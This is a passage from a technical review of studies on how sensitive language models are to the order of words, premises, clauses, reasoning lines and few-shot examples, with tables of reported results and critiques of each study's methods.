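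On MNLI, BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, scored 83.7% on the original sentences, 65.5% on shuffled ones and 79.4% on rebuilt ones. Rebuilding the sentences recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy using only the shuffled words and what GPT-2 had learned about English. Word order was therefore largely redundant in this task. The result also counts against the idea that BERT fully reconstructs shuffled sentences itself, since rebuilding them first would then not have helped so much.

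Redundancy of this kind is common in English. Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 some earlier text followed by seven tokens in unknown order. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) proposes measuring this redundancy as mutual information, the average amount that a scrambled sentence reveals about the original. The more it reveals, the less a model should need the order. The size of the effect varied by task, and order didn't matter for film reviews.

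Reconstruction fails when a sentence describes something unexpected. The words in "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" can also form "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse", which is more likely. A model that rebuilds the most likely order would get the first sentence wrong. Investigators can use such sentences to test whether a model uses the word order in the prompt or guesses it from the words.

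Asking a model to write out the original sentence is a more direct test. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, did this with scrambled letters rather than words, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". They tested separately whether models could restore the sentence and whether they could answer a question about it. They used news published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

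For the questions, they also replaced the letters with random ones, to find out how often a model could answer without a readable passage. They then calculated

(scrambled accuracy − random-letter accuracy) / (original accuracy − random-letter accuracy).

A score of 100% means scrambling did no harm, and 0% means the scrambled passage was no more useful than random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8% even with every word scrambled. When asked to restore the sentences, it reduced the number of single-letter edits needed to reach the original by more than 95%.

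On mathematics word problems with chain of thought, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, keywords alone clearly can't explain its stable accuracy. The evidence that it restores the text before answering is still indirect, because a model that can unscramble text on request may not do so as a step in another task.

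*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that models given scrambled expressions often recovered the meaning but put the characters in the wrong order. A model could therefore fail the restoration test and still understand the expression well enough to answer correctly.

### Order left behind in shuffled training data

Other evidence seemed to show that models hardly need word order even during training. A second 2021 paper led by Koustuv Sinha described versions of RoBERTa pretrained on text with the words of each sentence shuffled. After further training on GLUE tasks, these versions did almost as well as the normal model.

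Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested whether models trained on shuffled text lacked information about word order. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors for pairs of words to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the model trained on normal text and 71.8% for the one trained on shuffled text. It was right only 50.2% of the time for a third model, which had no positional encoding. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it cannot detect order without positional encoding.

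Some of this information came from how the earlier researchers had shuffled the text. RoBERTa splits rarer words into several tokens. The researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in their normal order, and the model could learn from them what it means for one token to follow another. In short sentences, words also often landed next to their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the tokens after splitting, a weak signal remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

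Their results also show that the choice of task matters. One test uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, and in English that depends on word order.

| Task | Normal training | Shuffled training | No positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
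| Working out a pronoun (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Training on shuffled text lowered scores by about two points on the first task but by more than ten on each of the others. Ravishankar and colleagues note that ReCoRD's creators had removed questions that simple cues could solve. The earlier finding that word order hardly matters was therefore partly due to the use of GLUE as the test.

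### Moving phrases while keeping the meaning

The studies described so far mostly destroyed or changed the meaning of a sentence. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tried to preserve it. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others ranging from 270 million parameters (a Google model) to 235 billion (a Qwen model). They used three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; SQuAD, in which the model finds an answer in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, which tests whether answers about medical cases follow clinical guidelines.

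A program identified the subject, object and other main parts of each sentence and checked which grammatical changes were possible. It picked one of these changes at random, and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the sentence to match. For example, one MMLU question began "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea that", and the new version began with the idea and ended "was proposed by Abraham Maslow". Other changes moved a question word or turned "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". In a separate test, Llama replaced words with synonyms without changing the sentence structure.

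The table gives the average drop in score and the agreement between the original and new rankings of the 23 models. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and falls by the same amount for each pair of models whose order is reversed.

| Benchmark | Fall, new structure | Fall, synonyms | Rank agreement, new structure | Rank agreement, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
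| MMLU (accuracy, out of 100) | 1.64 | 7.72 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) | 2.72 | 3.38 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AMEGA (guideline score, out of 50) | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means about 16 pairs switched order. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when the structure changed. Some of this instability may have little to do with grammar. On AMEGA, for example, four models originally scored between 37.3 and 38.1, so a small random change could reorder them. Kostić and colleagues set the temperature to zero but do not report how much the rankings change when the same prompts are rerun.

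The fall on MMLU is easier to trust, because random variation should produce roughly as many gains as losses. The fall was statistically significant for 19 of the 23 models after the structure changed. But the researchers used McNemar's test, so their results show the net loss and not the flip rate, which could be much higher.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on an abstract understanding of grammar. However, some of the synonyms changed more than the surface wording. In the Maslow question, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", but the original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, and a student who knew it might not recognise the replacement. Also, one would expect a small effect of sentence structure both from a model that understands grammar perfectly, since the meaning stayed the same, and from a model that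 ignores word order. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to add reorderings that change the correct answer and check that the model's answer changes with it.

The new structures also change more than word order. Turning an active sentence into a passive one adds words such as "was" and "by", so some of the fall could come from the added words.

The same study found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU but less on SQuAD. The MMLU result is partly due to the smallest models having little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the same as guessing among four options, and lost only 0.1 points when the structure changed.

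Languages with freer word order allow a cleaner test. In Hindi, small words after a noun mark its role, so speakers can move whole phrases to change the emphasis. For example, "Baccā maidān mẽ khel rahā hai" ("The child is playing in the field") can also end with "maidān mẽ" ("in the field"). Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) used this freedom in *Lost in Reordering* to reorder 1,319 school mathematics problems in Hindi and Malayalam. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each sentence into groups of words that belong together, then shuffled the groups within the sentence without adding or removing words or moving groups across punctuation or certain conjunctions.

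All six open models tested did worse on the reordered problems. With chain of thought and no worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6% in Hindi and from 84.5% to 75.0% in Malayalam. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell by about 15 points in each language. Adding three worked examples didn't remove the drop, and Gemma's loss in Hindi grew slightly, to 16.6 points. In the English experiment by Kostić and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B lost only 2.3 points on MMLU. However, the tasks differ as well as the languages, and a mathematics problem depends more than an MMLU question on which number belongs to which person or object.

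How much of this loss counts as a failure depends on whether the reordered problems were still clear. Nhayakkat and colleagues used software to score how similar each one was in meaning to its original. The Hindi versions scored about 98%, but random shuffles of the same problems scored 87% to 93%, so a high score is weak evidence that the meaning survived. In Malayalam, one of the four scoring programs gave the careful reordering 89.4% and the random one 88.8%. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether the problems were still solvable. Having native speakers solve the reordered problems would be a stronger check, because a grammatical sentence can still be hard to follow when every phrase is in an unusual place.

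## Reordered premises and reasoning steps

It is hard to be sure that a Hindi mathematics problem stays as clear when its phrases are moved. Deduction problems largely avoid this doubt, because the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. For example, "If Alice is duve, then she is fum. If Alice is fum, then she is wozz. Alice is duve" implies that Alice is wozz in all six possible orders. The sentences describe no events, so readers can't mistake their order for an order in time, as they could with the coloured balls. Everyday knowledge doesn't help either, because the key words are invented.

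A program can find the correct answer by forward chaining. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions it has already established, and repeats this until no new facts follow. The order of the rules affects how long this takes but not the result. Suppose 12 rules form a single chain, and the program goes down the list, applying each rule it can. It needs one pass if the rules are in the order of the proof, but 12 if they are in reverse, because each pass then establishes only one new fact.

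A language model that writes out a proof also has to find the next usable rule at each step. It may go through the rules in the order listed, even though the causal mask does not force it to, because it can attend to every rule by the time it starts writing.

### If-then rules in and out of proof order

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested problems of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now outdated. Each problem lists rules with up to three conditions, such as "If feg and tess, then rabe", followed by facts about Alice. The question is whether Alice has some further property.

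The answer is always yes, so a model could answer every question correctly without reading the rules. Chen and colleagues therefore asked models for a proof that names the fact or rule behind each step, and counted a response as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules. For each length, the researchers generated 200 problems and put the rules of each problem in five different orders. They also made versions with five or ten distractors, which are rules that the proof doesn't need. They set the temperature to zero and gave no worked examples.

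To measure how far each order was from the order of the proof, they used Kendall's tau, which also measures agreement between rankings of models. It compares every pair of rules:

tau = (pairs in proof order − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

Four rules make six pairs. In the order 2-1-3-4, only rules 1 and 2 are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for proof order and −1 for its exact reverse, and random orders average 0. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.5 means about a quarter of them are reversed.

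The table gives the share of valid proofs for problems that needed 12 rules and had no distractors.

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof order (tau = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| tau = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| tau = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| tau = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Reverse order (tau = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

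All four models did best in proof order. GPT-4-turbo fell from 193 valid proofs out of 200 in that order to between 152 and 169 in the others. There is no baseline from repeated runs, but random variation can't explain a drop that large. The effect depended on problem length, since GPT-4-turbo proved about 99% of the four-rule problems in any order.

PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from the order of the proof, but GPT-4-turbo did not. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4-turbo generally did better with the exact reverse than with other shuffled orders. They suggest that reverse order suits backward chaining, in which a reasoner starts from the conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it. This doesn't explain why, with 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo did worst at a tau of 0.5, the shuffled order closest to the proof. With five distractors, it proved 49.5% of the 12-rule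 problems at a tau of 0.5, 61.5% at 0 and 72.5% at −1. Perhaps a list that mostly follows the proof leads a model to keep using the rules in the order listed, even where the proof needs a different order.

Distractors made the problems harder in every order. With ten distractors, GPT-4-turbo proved 57.5% of the 12-rule problems in proof order and an average of 40.0% in the three shuffled orders. Shuffling lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points as it did without distractors, but the relative drop was larger, at 30% compared with 16%.

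With distractors in the list, a model might also fail because it overlooks rules in some parts of the prompt. To check this, Chen and colleagues put all the useful rules at the beginning, middle or end of the list. In all three positions, PaLM 2-L solved 67% or 68% of the eight-rule problems when the useful rules were in proof order, but only 39% or 40% when they were reversed. The order of the useful rules therefore mattered far more than their position in the prompt.

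### Invented facts

The most common error was usually an invented fact, one that the problem didn't state and the model hadn't proved. PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5% of its responses in proof order and 30.0% in reverse order. According to Chen and colleagues, the models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule had a condition that hadn't been established, a model would sometimes simply assert it. GPT-3.5-turbo more often claimed, wrongly, that the conclusion didn't follow. It did this in 24.5% of its responses in proof order and in at least half of them in the three shuffled orders.

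If the researchers had scored only the verdicts instead of whole proofs, they would have found almost no effect of order on PaLM 2-L. The model wrongly rejected the conclusion in at most 2% of its responses in any order, but its share of valid proofs fell by 30 points.

Chen and colleagues say that models are much more sensitive to premise order than people are. They cite a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues, who found that order had no significant effect on inferences of the form "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q". But that study changed only whether the rule or the fact came first, so it is weak evidence about how people would do on these problems, which require working through a shuffled list of 12 rules.

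### Reordered arithmetic problems

Arithmetic word problems are closer to ordinary use, but they are harder to reorder without changing their content because they often tell a story. Chen and colleagues chose problems with at least five sentences from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and left out those whose sentences could not be reordered without changing the answer. They kept the last sentence in place and rearranged the others, which gave them 220 pairs of original and reordered problems.

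The last two columns of the table follow from the percentages that they report.

| Model | Original | Reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

Gemini's accuracy fell by about 11 points, but its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 30% of the problems. As in the earlier example with 100 questions, some of these changes cancelled each other out in the overall accuracy.

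However, the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail. A program tried different orderings of a problem until it found one, and the researchers could then base their rewritten version on that ordering if it kept the correct answer. A problem with four movable sentences has 23 other orders. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing on each, it would fail on at least one about 69% of the time. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical reordering. Counting a sentence pair as solved when one shuffle out of 100 succeeds has the opposite bias.

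The researchers also allowed small changes in wording, so the order was sometimes not the only thing that changed. In one problem, a student may avoid handing in his homework because of a substitute teacher, an extension for the class or an excuse about his dog. Moving the sentence about the extension earlier meant changing "Even if the normal teacher comes in" to "If the normal teacher comes in". GPT-4-turbo then left out the 50% chance of a substitute and answered 48% instead of the correct 24%.

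Some of the reordered problems also have the same difficulty with time order as the coloured balls problem. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. He then spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last, as "He lost 10 bills while getting home." All four models solved the original problem and failed the reordered one. The response that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 bills at the end, which gives 290 bills instead of 240.

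The words "while getting home" still place the loss before the spending, so the correct answer is the same, but a person reading quickly could make the same mistake. Overlooking time order accounted for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors on reordered problems that it had solved in their original order, and for 22% to 35% of the other models' errors.

### The verbalization hypothesis

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for these failures in *The Curse of Verbalization*. A model solves a problem by writing about it, so it has to mention the given information in some order. They suggest that training on human text gives models a strong tendency to follow the prompt's order, which causes trouble when the solution needs a different order.

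To test this, they used problems from GSM8K and from two harder sources, the MATH dataset and the American mathematics competition AIME. They chose only problems in which the information came in a different order than in the published solution. GPT-4o listed the necessary information in the order of the solution. Then, without seeing the solution again, it rewrote each problem twice, once in that order (the aligned version) and once in the opposite order (the reversed version).

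The models attempted each version up to 15 times. Aligned versions raised the share of problems that GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got right in most attempts. Reversed versions tended to lower that share, but by less.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They limited its output to 256 or 512 tokens on MATH and to 2,048 or 4,096 on AIME. Under every limit, the share of problems it solved at least once was highest for the aligned versions and lowest for the reversed ones. But the share it got right in most attempts differed only slightly between versions, with no clear pattern on MATH. The researchers had expected alignment to help most when the model had little room to write, but it did not. Such tight limits make it hard to tell how much order matters when the model can finish its reasoning.

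The main problem with this experiment is that GPT-4o rewrote the questions and may have made them clearer as well as reordering them. Zhou and colleagues describe no check that the rewritten problems kept their meaning. The reversed versions are a partial control, because GPT-4o rewrote those too. GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH did slightly better on the reversed versions than on the originals, as one would expect if rewriting alone helps a little. The gap between the aligned and reversed versions is therefore better evidence of the effect of order than the gap between the aligned versions and the originals, although the two rewrites can also differ in wording.

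For more direct evidence about the order of writing, the researchers made up 300 mathematics questions for each of 12 models, with nonsense terms such as "plumbus" in place of nouns. The questions have no answers, so knowledge of mathematics cannot determine which term a model should discuss first. The researchers compared the order of the terms in the question with their order in the response:

flexibility = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence.

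A score of 0 means that the response mentions the terms exactly as the question does. Models with higher scores tended to rank better on LMArena, a public leaderboard. The scores had a correlation of −0.87 with coding rank and −0.85 with mathematics rank (negative because first place is the lowest number). There were exceptions, such as a Llama 3.1 model that ranked 108th in coding with a score of 0.574, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 21st with 0.559.

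This measure doesn't clearly separate reordering from repetition. Zhou and colleagues argue that dividing by length corrects for repetition, since a response with the order "cba" scores 0.67 against a question with "abc", while "aabbcc" scores only 0.5. But a response that mentions each term three times, still in the original order, also scores 0.67. With five mentions of each, it scores 0.8, higher than any of the 12 models scored. Reasoning models write at length and return to the same terms, so they could score highly without changing the order much.

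Zhou and colleagues asked three open models to list the information in the right order before solving the problem, which should help if the order of writing is the obstacle. They found no consistent benefit. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 38.9% to 42.6%, Mixtral 8x7B fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, and Gemma 3 stayed at 59.3%. They suspect that the original order has already shaped the model's internal states before it writes the list. The invented facts in the deduction experiment fit the idea that models write in the order they read, but the evidence that this tendency causes the errors is still limited.

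### Chains of comparisons in newer models

By contrast, an October 2026 study by Jiang and Zhai appears to show that the order of premises hardly matters. They gave models a series of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about the order of the two people at the ends of the line. The lines had 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems for each length. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

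In the main experiment, the second version of each problem reordered the statements and also rewrote some of them in converse form, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". A separate comparison tested each change on its own. On the original prompts, GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-5 answered 94.1% correctly. The table shows each model's accuracy on the second prompt and how often its answer matched the one it gave to the original.

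| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 agreement | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| New order only | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| All statements in converse form, same order | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Converse form and new order | 84.1% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 81.2% |

Reordering alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every statement cost GPT-4.1 a further 9.1 points and GPT-5 a further 11.2.

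But we can learn very little about the effect of order from the small change in accuracy, because the statements in the original prompts were already in random order. A second random order is, on average, no harder than the first.

Agreement is the better measure, and it shows an effect. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 7.4% of problems after reordering, compared with 3.6% when it received the identical prompt again. For GPT-5, the figures were 8.9% and 6.3%. Across the GPT models, agreement after reordering was between 2.3 and 7.9 points below the repeated-run baseline. Order therefore influenced some answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out.

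Rewriting still had the larger effect, lowering agreement by another 12.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.7 for GPT-5. However, the converse form also swaps the two names, so it changes the word order within each sentence as well as the relation.

On long problems, mean accuracy can hide how often a model gets only one of the two versions right. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1's mean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 73.1% as the line grew from 4 to 1,024 people. The share of problems it got right in both versions (R) fell further, from 97.0% to 56.8%. It got 32.7% of the longest problems right in exactly one version (U).

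With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each gave the same answer to both versions about 67% of the time. After correction for chance agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 and GPT-5 only 0.16, because GPT-5 favoured one of the two answers more strongly.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that lets users choose how much it reasons before answering. The table shows its results for lines of up to 1,024 people. The second version again changes both the order and some of the wording.

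| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, second version | Agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0.47 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 0.91 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 0.97 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.99 |

With no reasoning, agreement was 11 points below the repeated-run baseline of 90.3%. With medium effort, it was only 0.4 points below a baseline of 98.8%, so order and wording had almost no effect on agreement. The second version still took more reasoning. At high effort, GPT-5.4 used an average of 3,455 reasoning tokens on it, compared with 2,052 on the original.

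The improvement did not extend to lines of 2,048 people, where high effort gave 94.0% accuracy on the original prompts but only 65.0% on the second versions. Length may not be the only reason, because Jiang and Zhai rewrote a continuous stretch at one end of the line in the shorter problems but randomly chosen statements in the longer ones.

At this length, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time with low effort and 67.0% with high effort. But nearly all of the agreement at low effort came from the model favouring one answer, and the corrected score was only 0.05.

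### Why the two sets of results differ

Several differences between the experiments could explain why order mattered so much more in 2024. Jiang and Zhai asked about the ends of a line, which allowed the shortcut of relying on a single statement, while the deduction problems of Chen and colleagues required a proof with every step in place. Jiang and Zhai also scored only yes/no answers. If Chen and colleagues had scored only PaLM 2-L's verdicts, order would have seemed to hardly matter to that model either.

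The two studies also started from different orders. Chen and colleagues compared shuffled rules with rules in proof order, the order in which every model did best. Jiang and Zhai compared one random order with another. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-4-turbo scored 82.0% at a tau of 0 and 84.5% at a tau of −0.5, so comparing only those two orders would have shown slightly higher accuracy for the one further from proof order.

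Jiang and Zhai accidentally showed how much a particular order can matter. Each prompt begins with a list of everyone's names, and an early version of their program put these names in the same order as the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on the original problems with these lists and 77.3% with shuffled ones. A smaller Qwen model that they trained on the ordered lists reached at least 99% at every length, but scored 62.3% on the original problems after they shuffled the names. The order revealed the answer rather than making the reasoning easier to follow, but comparing one random list with another would still not have shown how much the models relied on the ordered names.

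The models also differ. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are newer than the 2024 models, but they answered without a chain of thought, while the older models wrote out proofs. Jiang and Zhai also tested if-then rules, and reordering those would have allowed a closer comparison, but they changed only the wording. With 32 rules, all eight models in that test scored within four points of guessing on the original prompts. GPT-4.1 had scored 99.5% on lines of 32 people, which suggests that the questions about lines are much easier.

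These explanations are compatible, and the two experiments can't show how much each contributes. An investigator could find out by giving a current model the same rules in proof order and in shuffled order, with and without a chain of thought, and scoring its verdicts and proofs separately.

### Clause order in satisfiability problems

A less orderly list is sometimes easier for a model. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of logic problem called 2-SAT. Each statement, or clause, gives two conditions, at least one of which must hold, as in "Either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team." The model has to decide whether any assignment of people to teams satisfies every clause and, if so, give one. Because every clause has to hold, their order cannot affect the correct answer.

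As in the deduction experiment, a correct verdict can be misleading. For one type of solvable problem with 50 clauses, every GPT-OSS-120B response correctly stated that a solution existed, but only 8.3% contained a valid one. The researchers therefore scored the assignments for solvable problems.

Researchers compared four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, on clauses in the order their program had generated them and in random order. The difference between the two orders was statistically significant for every type of problem they tested. Shuffling made some problems harder, including those with a "backbone", a set of variables that have the same value in every solution.

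Shuffling helped with another type of problem, in which pairs of clauses require two variables to match or to differ, and the program puts related clauses next to each other. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that these groups mislead the models into committing early to a wrong structure, and that shuffling breaks the groups up. This explanation is uncertain, because they also report that all the models correctly identified such relations when the clauses were in their original order. The result resembles GPT-4-turbo's poor performance when the rules mostly followed the order of the proof, since in both cases models did worse on a more orderly list than on a more random one.

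Moving a single clause had less effect. Some of the problems contain two groups of clauses connected only by one "bridge" clause. The position of the bridge made no significant difference, even though a solver that worked through the clauses in order might have to revise earlier choices when it reached a late bridge. Es-sebbani and colleagues say the models often began by restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints. However, shuffling all the clauses did affect results on these same problems, so restating them did not make the models fully independent of order.

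### Shuffled lines of finished reasoning

In all these experiments, the reordering came before the model started to write. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (May 2026) instead reordered reasoning that a model had already written, shuffling whole lines as well as single words. Three models each solved the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times. The researchers then shuffled the lines of each chain of thought and gave it back to the model that had written it. They began the model's answer with "Thus, the answer is" so that it had to answer at once instead of solving the problem again. They ran similar tests with programming and science questions.

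| Model | Mathematics, in order | Mathematics, shuffled | Programming, in order | Programming, shuffled | Science, in order | Science, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33% | 90.94% | 50.25% | 43.38% | 71.21% | 71.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.67% | 89.67% | 63.48% | 61.03% | 78.79% | 78.79% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00% | 78.00% | 55.91% | 46.31% | 58.08% | 55.56% |

Shuffling the lines made almost no difference in mathematics. The paper's abstract gives the loss from shuffling as less than half a point, but its results for programming include losses of up to 9.6 points. A likely reason is that a program stops working if its lines are in the wrong order, so a shuffled draft is harder to copy from.

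Without the reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4% on the mathematics problems and the other two models scored zero. But the reasoning usually contains the answer, often several times, so a model may only have to find it. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3% with the lines in order and to 71.3% with the lines shuffled.

Even 71.3% doesn't mean that the model could follow a shuffled argument. One problem is to add up all the number bases above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. The chain of thought contains the line "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70". When 70 is masked, the model only has to add 21 and 49, which it can do wherever the line appears.

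Order made more difference when the text contained false answers. The researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy stayed at 91.3% with the lines in order, but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with the lines shuffled. The original order may have helped the model tell the true answer from the false ones.

As with the shuffled words, these results don't show that a model could reason in any order, and the researchers limit their claim to extracting answers. In the problem about number bases, the model first worked out that b + 7 must divide 56. This left 28 and 56 as possible values of b + 7, so b had to be 21 or 49. The model could add these two values only after finding them. Each line depended on earlier ones, and the researchers shuffled the lines only after the model had written them. To test whether order matters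 while a model is solving a problem, researchers would have to stop it partway, shuffle the lines written so far and let it continue.

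## Reordered examples and the test for Bayesian learning

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt usually don't depend on one another, so their order seems to matter even less than the order of premises in a proof. For instance, a prompt might contain four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a review for the model to label. Hobbhahn and Lieberum rearranged the sentences inside their examples, but researchers can also leave each example intact and change only the order of the examples.

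In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four such examples on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on film reviews, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. Larger models were more stable on some tasks but not on others. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

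With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. Correcting for this raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. No order worked well across models, either. With one order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had an accuracy of 88.7%, but the 0.8-billion version had 51.6%. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

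### Changing the order or changing the examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found order effects in newer models too. They asked whether the order of the examples matters as much as the choice of examples, which researchers have studied more. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic and solving mathematics problems. For each task, they made 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 orders, and tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions.

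To measure the effect of order, they took the standard deviation of accuracy across the 10 orders of each set and averaged over the sets. To measure the effect of selection, they took the standard deviation across the 10 sets in each order and averaged over the orders. The effect was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 points for selection, which is about 14% larger. The effect of selection was 46% larger in mathematics and 9% larger in classification. For GPT-5-nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.34 points compared with 1.98. That difference came mainly from three of the seven tasks, and the effects were about equal on the other four.

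Li and colleagues report no repeated-run baseline, which matters when spreads are as small as two points. If a model had an independent 60% chance of getting each of 500 questions right, its accuracy over repeated runs of one prompt would have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. Real models answer most questions more consistently than that, so the noise should be smaller, but it adds to both measurements and makes them look more alike.

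Another of their experiments shows that noise can't explain all of the differences between orders. They tried 128 orders, picked the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 development questions, and tested it on 500 different questions. The chosen order nearly always beat the average order, which wouldn't happen if its lead on the development questions had been luck. The largest gain was on a task with 14 categories, where the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 32.6% to 63.7%. However, these gains didn't carry over between tasks. The best order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another.

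"The same order" is also hard to define for two different sets of examples. Li and colleagues sorted each set alphabetically, by label first where there were labels, and then applied the same rearrangement to each. With mathematics problems, the third example in one set then has no particular relation to the third in another. Changing the set therefore changes the order too, in effect, and the figure for selection probably includes some of the effect of order. If it includes all of it, and the two effects are independent, the examples themselves contribute only √(2.25² − 1.97²), or about 1.1 points. This calculation is rough, since it uses averages over many models, but it suggests that the comparison may understate the importance of order.

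### Exchangeable evidence

Order effects like these bear on the popular explanation that models learn from examples by doing something close to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of all the evidence is the product of the probabilities of the individual observations. A product is the same in any order, so the order of the observations can't affect what the learner predicts next.

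Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define a sequence as exchangeable if, for every length n and every permutation σ,

p(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = p(z_σ(1), z_σ(2), …, z_σ(n)).

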